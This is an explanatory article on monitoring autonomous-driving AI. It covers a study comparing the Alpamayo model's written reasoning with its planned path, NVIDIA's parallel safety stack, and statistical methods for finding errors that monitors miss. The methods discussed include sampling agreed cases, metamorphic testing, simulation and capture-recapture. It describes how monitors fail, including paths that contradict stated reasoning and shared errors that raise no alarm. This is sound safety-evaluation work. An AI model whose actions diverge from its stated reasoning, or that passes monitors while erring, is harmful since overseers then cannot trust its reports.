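The main monitor in Yu and colleagues' study compares a driving model's stated reasoning with its planned path. The model, Alpamayo 1.5, is an open model from NVIDIA with 10 billion parameters. For each decision, it writes a short piece of reasoning, such as "slow down for the red traffic light ahead", and plans a path for the next 6.4 seconds. The researchers ran it in simulated scenes that NVIDIA had rebuilt from real drives, and collected 150 pairs of reasoning and path.

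They first judged each piece of reasoning without looking at the path. They counted it as reliable if it described the scene correctly, proposed a safe manoeuvre and made sense. Of the 150 pieces, 100 passed. Of the 50 that failed, 43 described the scene wrongly or claimed something that the images did not support, such as that a vehicle was directly ahead when it was in the next lane.

Among the 100 pairs with reliable reasoning, 26 paths contradicted the reasoning and 74 matched it. Seven of the contradictory paths were unsafe (about 27%), compared with two of the matching ones (about 3%). A contradiction therefore helps identify unsafe paths, as does a disagreement between two driving systems.

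To detect contradictions automatically, the researchers gave the reasoning and the path to a "judge", usually a language model, which scored how well the two matched. In the best version, the judge also received the path's position relative to the lane, so that following a bend did not look like a lane change. The table compares this version with monitors that ignore the reasoning. The last column covers a separate set of 15 unsafe paths that the researchers hand-picked from hazardous or unusual scenes.

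| Monitor | Unsafe paths flagged (of 9) | False alarms (of 91 safe paths) | Unsafe paths flagged in the separate set (of 15) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SelfOracle, simple autoencoder | 3 | 16 | 1 |
| SelfOracle, variational autoencoder | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Time Headway | 4 | 33 | 4 |
| Reasoning against path, judge with the fewest false alarms | 7 | 18 | 7 |
| Reasoning against path, fastest judge | 7 | 38 | 10 |

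Nine unsafe paths are too few for firm conclusions, and Yu and colleagues call the other monitors simple reference points. The simulator does not supply some information that stronger monitors need, such as the state of traffic lights. Still, SelfOracle's results are discouraging, because the separate set came from the type of scene that a detector of unfamiliar input should flag.

The judge with the fewest false alarms raised 25 alarms, of which 7 concerned an unsafe path. Some judges were also slow. The model can plan a new path every 0.1 seconds, but one judge took 3.75 seconds to check a typical path and another took 30.5 seconds, both longer than the 2.5 seconds available in the stopped-vehicle scene. The fastest judge took about 0.1 seconds. Waiting for two alarms in a row raised the share of one judge's alarms that were real contradictions from 58% to 88%, but lowered the share of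 contradictions it caught from 88% to 60%.

### Shared errors inside one model

Even a perfect judge would raise no alarm about the two unsafe paths that matched the reasoning. The disagreement check has the same basic problem. In the separate set, 5 of the 15 unsafe paths matched the reasoning.

These are not shared errors in the full sense, because the researchers had already judged the reasoning to be sound. The words described a safe manoeuvre, but the path carried it out unsafely. A phrase such as "nudge left" doesn't specify how far or how fast to move, so a path can match it and still be dangerous. These cases are closer to the steering check that could not detect a failure to brake, because in both the error lay in something the comparison did not cover.

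The clearer shared errors are probably among the 50 pairs that the researchers set aside because the reasoning was unreliable. In one pair, the model reasoned that the car should nudge left and overtake, although another car was approaching in the opposing lane. If the path does the same, the reasoning and the path share the error. One model produced both from the same images, so a single misperception can affect both, just as a shared camera can affect two driving systems. Of the 150 paths, 17 were unsafe, and 8 of those came with unreliable reasoning. The published results do not show how many of the 8 matched that reasoning. On the road, nobody would remove the unreliable reasoning first, so the monitor would have to handle it too.

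### NVIDIA's two driving systems in one car

NVIDIA does not rely on Alpamayo alone. Its software for the Mercedes-Benz CLA uses a learned system for the main driving task and runs a "parallel classical safety stack", a second complete set of driving software, beside it. TechInformed, a trade publication, describes this second stack as rule-based, and NVIDIA says the pair provides redundancy in sensing, planning and execution.

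In a January 2026 keynote, Jensen Huang, NVIDIA's chief executive, gave the fullest first-hand account of how the car chooses between the two stacks. According to Rev's transcript, *NVIDIA at CES 2026*, he said that they are "mirroring each other" and that a "policy and safety evaluator" decides which one drives. If the evaluator is very confident that Alpamayo can handle the situation safely, Alpamayo drives. Otherwise, the car goes back to the classical stack. Huang said the car has the second stack because nobody can know that a learned system is perfectly safe without driving it forever.

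By this account, the choice depends on confidence, not on whether the two stacks disagree. If Alpamayo is wrong but its confidence is high, and the classical stack would brake, a disagreement check would raise an alarm, but an evaluator that looked only at confidence would leave Alpamayo in control. If both would hold speed but Alpamayo's confidence is low, the evaluator would switch to the classical stack, which would make the same mistake. Switching prevents a collision only if the evaluator detects low confidence and the classical stack is right.

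The real design may be better than this. In describing its Halos safety system, NVIDIA mentions rule-based guardrails that include their own perception and active safety functions. These might overrule Alpamayo even when its confidence is high. However, NVIDIA does not appear to have published how the evaluator measures confidence, whether it compares the two planned paths, which command has priority in a conflict, or how often the car switches. It is also unclear how far the two stacks share cameras, maps and labelled data. Without these details, outsiders cannot estimate how many shared errors would remain.

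Safety certification is not enough on its own. NVIDIA describes the classical stack's perception and planning as safety-certified, and Huang said the same of every line of code in the system. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues explain that established automotive safety standards address hardware and software faults, and that a car without any such faults can still crash because its decision-making logic is bad.

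### The driver as a check

The CLA has a level 2 driver-assistance system, which a human driver must supervise at all times. The driver judges the car's behaviour by looking at the road, so an attentive driver can catch a shared error that does not show in either system's output. A driver also recognises an overturned lorry or a closed lane without having seen labelled images of one.

Some causes of failure, such as fog and low sun, can hide a vehicle from the driver as well as from the cameras. The driver also sees only what the car does, not its planned path, so can't notice a failure to brake until the car should have started slowing down. Suppose a driver at 72 km/h expects the car to brake gently, at 2 m/s², for the stopped vehicle. The car should then start to slow down 100 metres before it. If it doesn't, an attentive driver has 2.5 seconds before the gap shrinks to 50 metres, where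 stopping requires braking at 4 m/s², and another 1.25 seconds before stopping requires 8 m/s².

A driver who looks up only when an alarm sounds has no time to respond to a shared error, because it triggers no alarm. Suppose the primary system makes 100 errors, of which 60 raise an alarm and 40 are shared. An attentive driver who catches 90% of all errors misses 10, while a driver who relies on the alarm and catches 90% of the errors that raise it misses 46, which is 6 of those errors plus all 40 shared ones.

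The disagreement check can make matters worse if it makes the driver watch less closely. Suppose the alarms help an attentive driver catch 57 of the 60 errors instead of 54. If the same driver starts to assume that no alarm means no error, and catches fewer than 33 of the 40 shared errors instead of 36, more errors get through than with no check.

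## Finding shared errors by reviewing cases in which the systems agreed

Engineers who study a recording after the drive can also review the scenes that raised no alarm, which contain all of the check's misses. They need these scenes to calculate the miss rate, even though the alarms are fewer and a larger share of them contain errors.

The miss rate, which is the share of the primary system's errors that raise no alarm, cannot be calculated from the alarms alone. Suppose engineers review 10,000 alarms and find that the primary system was wrong in 2,000. If the primary made no errors in the scenes where the systems agreed, the miss rate is zero. If it made 1,000, the miss rate is a third, and if it made 8,000, the miss rate is 80%.

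Alarms can still show how often they are correct and which system is wrong more often. A shared error adds one to both systems' totals, so it doesn't change the difference between them. In the ImageNet experiment, only ResNet was wrong on 5.0% of the images and only VGG on 8.8%, so VGG's error rate must be 3.8 percentage points higher, however many errors they share. *Relative Accuracy of Nucleic Acid Amplification Tests and Culture in Detecting Chlamydia* (Cheng, Macaluso and colleagues, 2001) uses relative measures for a similar reason. Earlier studies had confirmed only some of the conflicting test results, which makes absolute accuracy figures less trustworthy than comparisons.

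### The dispute over discrepant analysis

Medical researchers have argued about this problem since the 1990s. To evaluate a new test for an infection, they need to know who is infected, but often no perfect test exists. In discrepant analysis, a laboratory runs the new test and an older one on every specimen, then runs a third test only on specimens where the first two conflict. It counts all matching results as correct.

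*Assessing the Accuracy of a New Diagnostic Test* (Alonzo and Pepe, 1998) applies the method to 324 specimens tested for chlamydia, a bacterial infection. The new test was an enzyme immunoassay (EIA), the older one was cell culture, and the third was PCR, which detects the bacterium's DNA.

| EIA | Culture | Specimens | Retested in discrepant analysis? | Positive by PCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Positive | 20 | No | Not needed |
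| Positive | Negative | 7 | Yes | 4 |
| Negative | Positive | 3 | Yes | 2 |
| Negative | Negative | 294 | No | 2 |

Discrepant analysis counts 26 infections (20 + 4 + 2). EIA detected 24 of them, so its sensitivity (the share of infections it detects) appears to be 92.3%. Alonzo and Pepe count a specimen as infected if either culture or PCR is positive, whatever the EIA result. This "composite reference standard" gives 29 infections and a sensitivity of 82.8%. Two of the three extra infections come from the 294 specimens that discrepant analysis never retests. The third comes from a specimen that was positive by culture but negative by PCR.

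If PCR had been positive for nine of those 294 specimens instead of two, sensitivity by the composite standard would have been 66.7%, but discrepant analysis would still have given 92.3%.

The bias arises because only conflicting results are retested. A retest can show that an apparent error by the new test was actually correct, but errors in matching results are never found. Hadgu (1996) pointed out in *The discrepancy in discrepant analysis* that the estimates remain too high even if the third test is perfect. For the same reason, a person who reviews only the alarms cannot correct an estimate of the miss rate, even if they judge every alarm correctly.

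According to Alonzo and Pepe, the results in Green, Black and Johnson's *Evaluation of Bias in Diagnostic-Test Sensitivity and Specificity Estimates* (1998) show that discrepant analysis estimates sensitivity poorly but specificity, the share of uninfected people who test negative, reasonably well. In some situations, its bias is also smaller than the bias from trusting culture alone. Hadgu rejected this partial defence in *Discrepant analysis* (1999), using a published example in which both estimates could be far too high. He also objected on principle to using a new test to help determine who has the disease.

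The partial defence offers little reassurance about a disagreement check, because the method does worst on shared errors, which are the ones that matter here. By the composite standard, EIA missed five infections. Culture detected three of them and missed the other two. Someone who examined only the conflicts between the tests would have found only the first three, and concluded that every infection EIA misses produces a disagreement.

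The US Food and Drug Administration's 2007 notice, *Guidance for Industry and Food and Drug Administration Staff*, draws special attention to the problems with retesting conflicting results, but the practice continues. In *Multicenter evaluation of the multiplex polymerase chain reaction QIAstat-Dx Meningitis/Encephalitis Panel*, researchers retested 62 conflicting results, and the new test's agreement with the comparison tests on positive results then rose to 95.3%.

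### Sampling agreement as well as alarms

Engineers can avoid this bias by reviewing a random sample of the cases in which the systems agreed.

1. Divide the recorded driving into short windows, such as one second each, and sort them into agreed and alarmed.
2. Draw a random sample from each group.
3. Judge the primary's decision in each sampled window against a reference that neither system supplied. Reviewers should not know which group a window came from, because they might look harder for errors if they knew it had raised an alarm.
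4. Multiply the errors found in each group by the number of recorded windows that each reviewed window represents.
5. Divide the estimated errors in the agreed group by the estimated errors in both groups.

The table shows the calculation for an invented set of recordings.

| | Agreed | Alarmed |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded windows | 1,000,000 | 10,000 |
| Reviewed windows | 3,000 | 1,000 |
| Recorded windows that each reviewed one represents | 333 | 10 |
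| Errors found in the review | 3 | 200 |
| Estimated errors in all recorded windows | 1,000 | 2,000 |

The estimated miss rate is 1,000 out of 3,000, or 33%. Without the weights, it would appear to be 3 out of 203, or 1.5%.

This estimate is imprecise because it is based on only three errors, and the sample could easily have contained one or seven by chance. The 95% range for the agreed group is about 200 to 2,900 errors, so the miss rate could be anywhere from 9% to 59%, a range that excludes 1.5%.

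Not all of these misses are shared errors. To count shared errors separately, reviewers also have to judge the secondary system's output in each window where the primary was wrong.

Alonzo and Pepe use the same weighting to reduce the cost of medical studies. In the chlamydia data, retesting half of the specimens that were negative by both EIA and culture, instead of all of them, would increase the standard error of the sensitivity estimate by only 15%.

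### When the sample contains no errors

Suppose the reviewers find no errors in the 3,000 agreed windows. The engineers can then be 95% confident only that the error rate is below about 3 divided by the number of windows reviewed, or 1 in 1,000. The million windows could therefore still contain up to about 1,000 errors. If the alarms exposed 2,000 errors, the miss rate could be as high as 1,000 out of 3,000, or a third.

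Reviewers would have to check about 30,000 windows without finding an error to lower the limit to 100 errors, and about 260,000 to lower it to 10. At 30 seconds per window, that is 250 hours and about 2,200 hours of review, compared with 25 hours for the original 3,000. The effort rises steeply, as it does when engineers try to prove that two systems' errors are almost uncorrelated.

The limit counts windows, and one mistake can last for several. A thousand wrong windows could be 200 mistakes of five seconds each.

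The estimate also assumes that the reviewers are right, which matters more when errors are rare. If they wrongly reject one correct decision in 1,000, they will report about three errors in a perfect sample of 3,000, which the weights will scale up to about 1,000 in the million windows. A second reviewer can quickly check the few rejected windows. Overlooked errors are harder to correct. If reviewers notice only half of the errors, finding none in 3,000 windows is consistent with up to about 2,000 errors in the million, instead of 1,000. Engineers can measure the share of errors that reviewers notice by mixing windows with known errors into the review.

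### Sampling risky scenes more heavily

A random sample of these cases consists mostly of uneventful driving. Engineers can find more errors by reviewing more scenes where shared errors are likely, such as those with fog, roadworks, or a lidar measurement in the planned path that neither system treated as an obstacle.

Suppose 50,000 of the million agreed windows are risky in this sense and contain 800 of the 1,000 errors. The other 950,000 windows contain the remaining 200. A simple random sample of 3,000 windows would contain about three errors. If the reviewers instead take 2,000 risky windows and 1,000 ordinary ones, they should find about 32 errors, nearly all in the risky group, which gives the engineers about ten times as many to study and repair.

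However, scaling 32 errors in 3,000 windows directly to a million would give almost 11,000 errors, more than ten times the real number. The weights have to match the new sample, in which each risky window represents 25 recorded windows and each ordinary one represents 950. The 32 errors therefore represent 800, the correct number for the risky group.

Even with the correction, the small sample of ordinary windows leaves a high upper limit on the number of errors. The sample of 1,000 will probably contain no errors, but by the same reasoning as before, there could still be up to about 2,850 among the 950,000 ordinary windows. That is nearly three times the limit for all the agreed windows when a random sample of 3,000 contains no errors. Sampling risky scenes heavily is better for finding errors to repair, but a safety claim also needs a large sample of ordinary driving.

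Every window must have some chance of selection. If engineers never sample clear-weather driving, no weight can correct for the errors there. They should also classify the windows before anyone reviews them, because moving a window into the risky group after finding an error in it would change the weights to fit the result.

### References that become available after the drive

A reviewer needs a reference to judge the decision against. A recording provides several that the car didn't have when it decided, and each misses different errors.

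| Reference | What it can reveal | Blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| Collision | A decision that ended in a crash | Wrong decisions that luck or other drivers made harmless |
| Near miss | A dangerously small gap or time to collision | Objects missing from the data used to calculate the gap |
| Hard braking | A late reaction to a hazard | Errors that nobody noticed or that someone corrected gently |
| Later frames | An object that both systems overlooked from further away | Objects that left the view or that the later labelling also misses |
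| Human driver's action | A scene in which a person chose differently | Hazards that the person also overlooked |

In the stopped-vehicle scene, suppose both systems hold speed 50 metres from the vehicle and the driver brakes at 30 metres. The car then has to decelerate at about 6.7 m/s², and its motion sensor records this even though neither system has detected the vehicle. At 30 metres the vehicle appears about 1.7 times as wide as it did at 50, so a program can recognise it in the later frames and trace it back to the frame in which both systems missed it.

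A search for near misses could fail in the same scene. If it calculates time to collision from the primary system's list of objects, it will leave out the overlooked vehicle, which isn't on that list. To include it, the search would have to use raw lidar distances or the vehicle traced from the later frames.

Some of these references can also make a correct decision look wrong. A car that stops properly for a red light may be hit from behind, and a driver may brake hard for a shadow that the system rightly ignored. Later frames can make a hazard look more obvious than it was. If a child runs out from behind a parked van, the recording shows that the child was there all along, but the car may have had no way to know. It is fairer to judge the system by whether it could have detected or expected the hazard in time.

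The driver's action is most informative when a person drives and both systems only record what they would have done, because the person then has to respond to every hazard. When the primary system drives, the person's judgement appears only in disengagements, which often happen for reasons other than an error.

Taking the majority judgment of several more driving systems as the reference for each window might require less work, but it could still miss shared errors, because a scene that misleads two driving systems may well mislead three more. Some medical studies use a similar method. *Multicenter Comparison of Nucleic Acid Amplification Tests* compared four tests by judging each one against the majority of the other three, so that no test's result counted toward its own reference.

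Combining references catches more shared errors but still misses some. For example, the outdated map leads both systems to drive at 80 km/h where the limit is now 50. On an empty road, nobody crashes or brakes, the later frames contain no missed object, and the human driver may also have been speeding, so a reviewer would have to notice the speed limit sign. Engineers can use the other references to choose cases for the risky group, but they still need people to review a random sample of the rest.

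### Changing the scene in a known way

Engineers can use metamorphic testing to find some errors without knowing the right decision. They change a scene in a way that should have a known effect on the system's output, run the system on both versions, and compare the outputs. The expected relationship between the outputs is called a metamorphic relation. The disagreement check instead compares two systems' outputs on the same scene.

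Suppose a white trailer has stopped under a dark sky, and both systems plan to brake at 4 m/s². Engineers edit the recording to make the sky bright. The trailer is still there, so a suitable relation is that planned braking should not fall by more than 0.5 m/s². If both systems now plan to hold their speed, the disagreement check finds no difference. But each system's planned braking has fallen by 4 m/s², which violates the relation and exposes the shared error.

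Now suppose the two systems approach an overturned lorry and neither recognises it as an obstacle. Both hold their speed under the dark sky and under the bright one. All four decisions are wrong, but both systems pass because the relation only requires planned braking to stay the same under both skies.

A different relation would expose this error. If engineers paste an overturned lorry into recordings of an empty lane, each system should slow down or plan a way round it. One such edit can provide thousands of tests without human labels, but someone first has to think of overturned lorries. The edit also has to be realistic. If the pasted lorry casts no shadow or appears to float above the road, a failure may be a reaction to the editing rather than to the lorry.

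Engineers also have to choose relations that allow reasonable changes in behaviour. Adding fog should not make the car speed up, but it may well make it slow down. A relation that required the same speed in fog would report good driving as an error.

### Searching for failures in simulation

A simulator can test more than an edited recording can, because the other road users can move differently and the car's decisions have consequences. It also tracks the position of every simulated object, so it can record a collision even with an object that both driving systems overlooked.

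Random simulated traffic produces few failures, so researchers look for ways to choose scenes that are more likely to produce them. *Misbehavior Forecasting for Focused Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (Naziri, Stocco and colleagues, 2025) describes Foresee, a tool that starts from simulated drives in which nothing went wrong. It uses the recorded positions and movements of vehicles and pedestrians to find moments when the car came close to a collision. It then cuts out a short section around each moment and reruns it with a small change, such as a different model of car or a different steering angle for the nearest vehicle.

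In one example, a slow vehicle crosses the automated car's path without a collision. When Foresee replaces the slow vehicle with a faster model, the two collide. In tests in the CARLA simulator, Foresee found 38% more failures than a version of the search that used SelfOracle, the detector of unfamiliar input, to choose the risky moments, and 129% more than a version that chose moments at random.

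Foresee tests one driving system at a time, but engineers could adapt the method to look for shared errors. They could take near misses in which the primary and secondary had agreed, alter the scenes, and run each system through them separately. A scene in which both systems crash is a joint failure, and comparing their decisions just before each crash would show whether it was a shared error. This search can produce many examples of shared errors, but it can't provide a miss rate because nobody knows how often the altered scenes occur on real roads.

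The simulator can also be wrong. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026), a review of 235 studies, explains that a simulator gives false confidence when it is easier than reality and false alarms when it creates problems of its own. If simulated fog hides less than real fog, both driving systems may detect a stopped vehicle that they would miss on the road. Naziri and colleagues encountered false alarms because some sensors on the simulated map can act as invisible objects, and vehicles placed on top of these sensors collide with them.

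These problems are not rare. Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco (*Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*, 2025) tested three lane-keeping systems in three simulators. On one 70-metre road with three bends, the same system stayed in its lane in one simulator and left it in the other two. They counted a failure as valid only if it also occurred in the other simulators. On average, only 47% of the failures they found with a single simulator were valid. The share rose to 70% when they searched with two simulators at once and favoured scenes that produced a failure in both.

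That is a clear improvement, but it relies on agreement between simulators, so it has the same weakness as a disagreement check. If all three simulators give wet roads too much grip, they can agree that a car stops in time when a real car would not. Lambertenghi and colleagues found that only 61 of the 235 studies measured how well simulation matched reality in more than one respect, such as both sensor data and vehicle motion. Engineers should therefore try to reproduce important results outside the simulator, for example with a soft dummy vehicle on a closed track.

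### Estimating the errors that nobody found

After several searches for shared errors, engineers can use the results of two of them to estimate how many errors are still missing from their list. Biologists use the same method, called capture-recapture, to count fish in a lake. They catch some fish, mark them, release them, and later check how many fish in a second catch have marks.

Suppose a search for hard braking finds 60 shared errors in a set of recordings, and a search of later frames finds 50. Thirty errors are on both lists. The later-frames search therefore found 30 of the 60 errors on the other list, or half. If it also finds half of all errors, its 50 errors imply a total of 100:

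estimated total = 60 × 50 / 30 = 100

The two lists contain 80 different errors (60 + 50 − 30), so about 20 would remain undiscovered.

This calculation assumes that the two searches are independent, meaning that errors found by one search are no more likely than other errors to be found by the second. That is doubtful here, because a large vehicle directly ahead is likely to cause hard braking and also to be obvious in later frames, while a closed but empty lane may not cause hard braking or be obvious later.

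Suppose the recordings contain another 50 shared errors that neither search can find. The real total is then 150, but the lists still contain 60 and 50 errors with 30 in common, so the estimate remains 100. If the searches had been independent, they would have had only 20 errors in common (60 × 50 / 150), and the formula would have given the right total. Positive dependence increases the overlap, which makes the estimate too low.

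Alonzo and Pepe describe the same effect in latent class analysis, a statistical method that estimates how many people are infected from the results of three or more imperfect tests. In their example, half of the people are infected, and each of three tests detects 80% of the infections. If all three miss the same people, 60% of the population test negative three times, and one in six of those is infected. A calculation that assumes that the tests miss infections independently would put the chance of infection in this group at less than 1%, because three misses in a row would be very unlikely. It would then estimate that about 40% of the population are infected instead of 50%.

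Dependence can also make the estimate too high. If one search mainly finds errors close to the car and the other mainly finds distant ones, few errors will appear on both lists, which inflates the estimate. The only guaranteed minimum is therefore the 80 errors on the lists, provided that reviewers have confirmed them.

A random sample can show how much the searches miss. Suppose reviewers find 20 shared errors in a random sample of agreed windows, and the hard-braking search had flagged only five of them. Because the sample is random, this suggests that the search finds about a quarter of all shared errors, so its 60 finds would imply a total of about 240. If there were a million agreed windows and each error lasted one window, the reviewers would have had to check about 83,000 windows to find 20 errors. They could then estimate the total directly from that sample, without capture-recapture.
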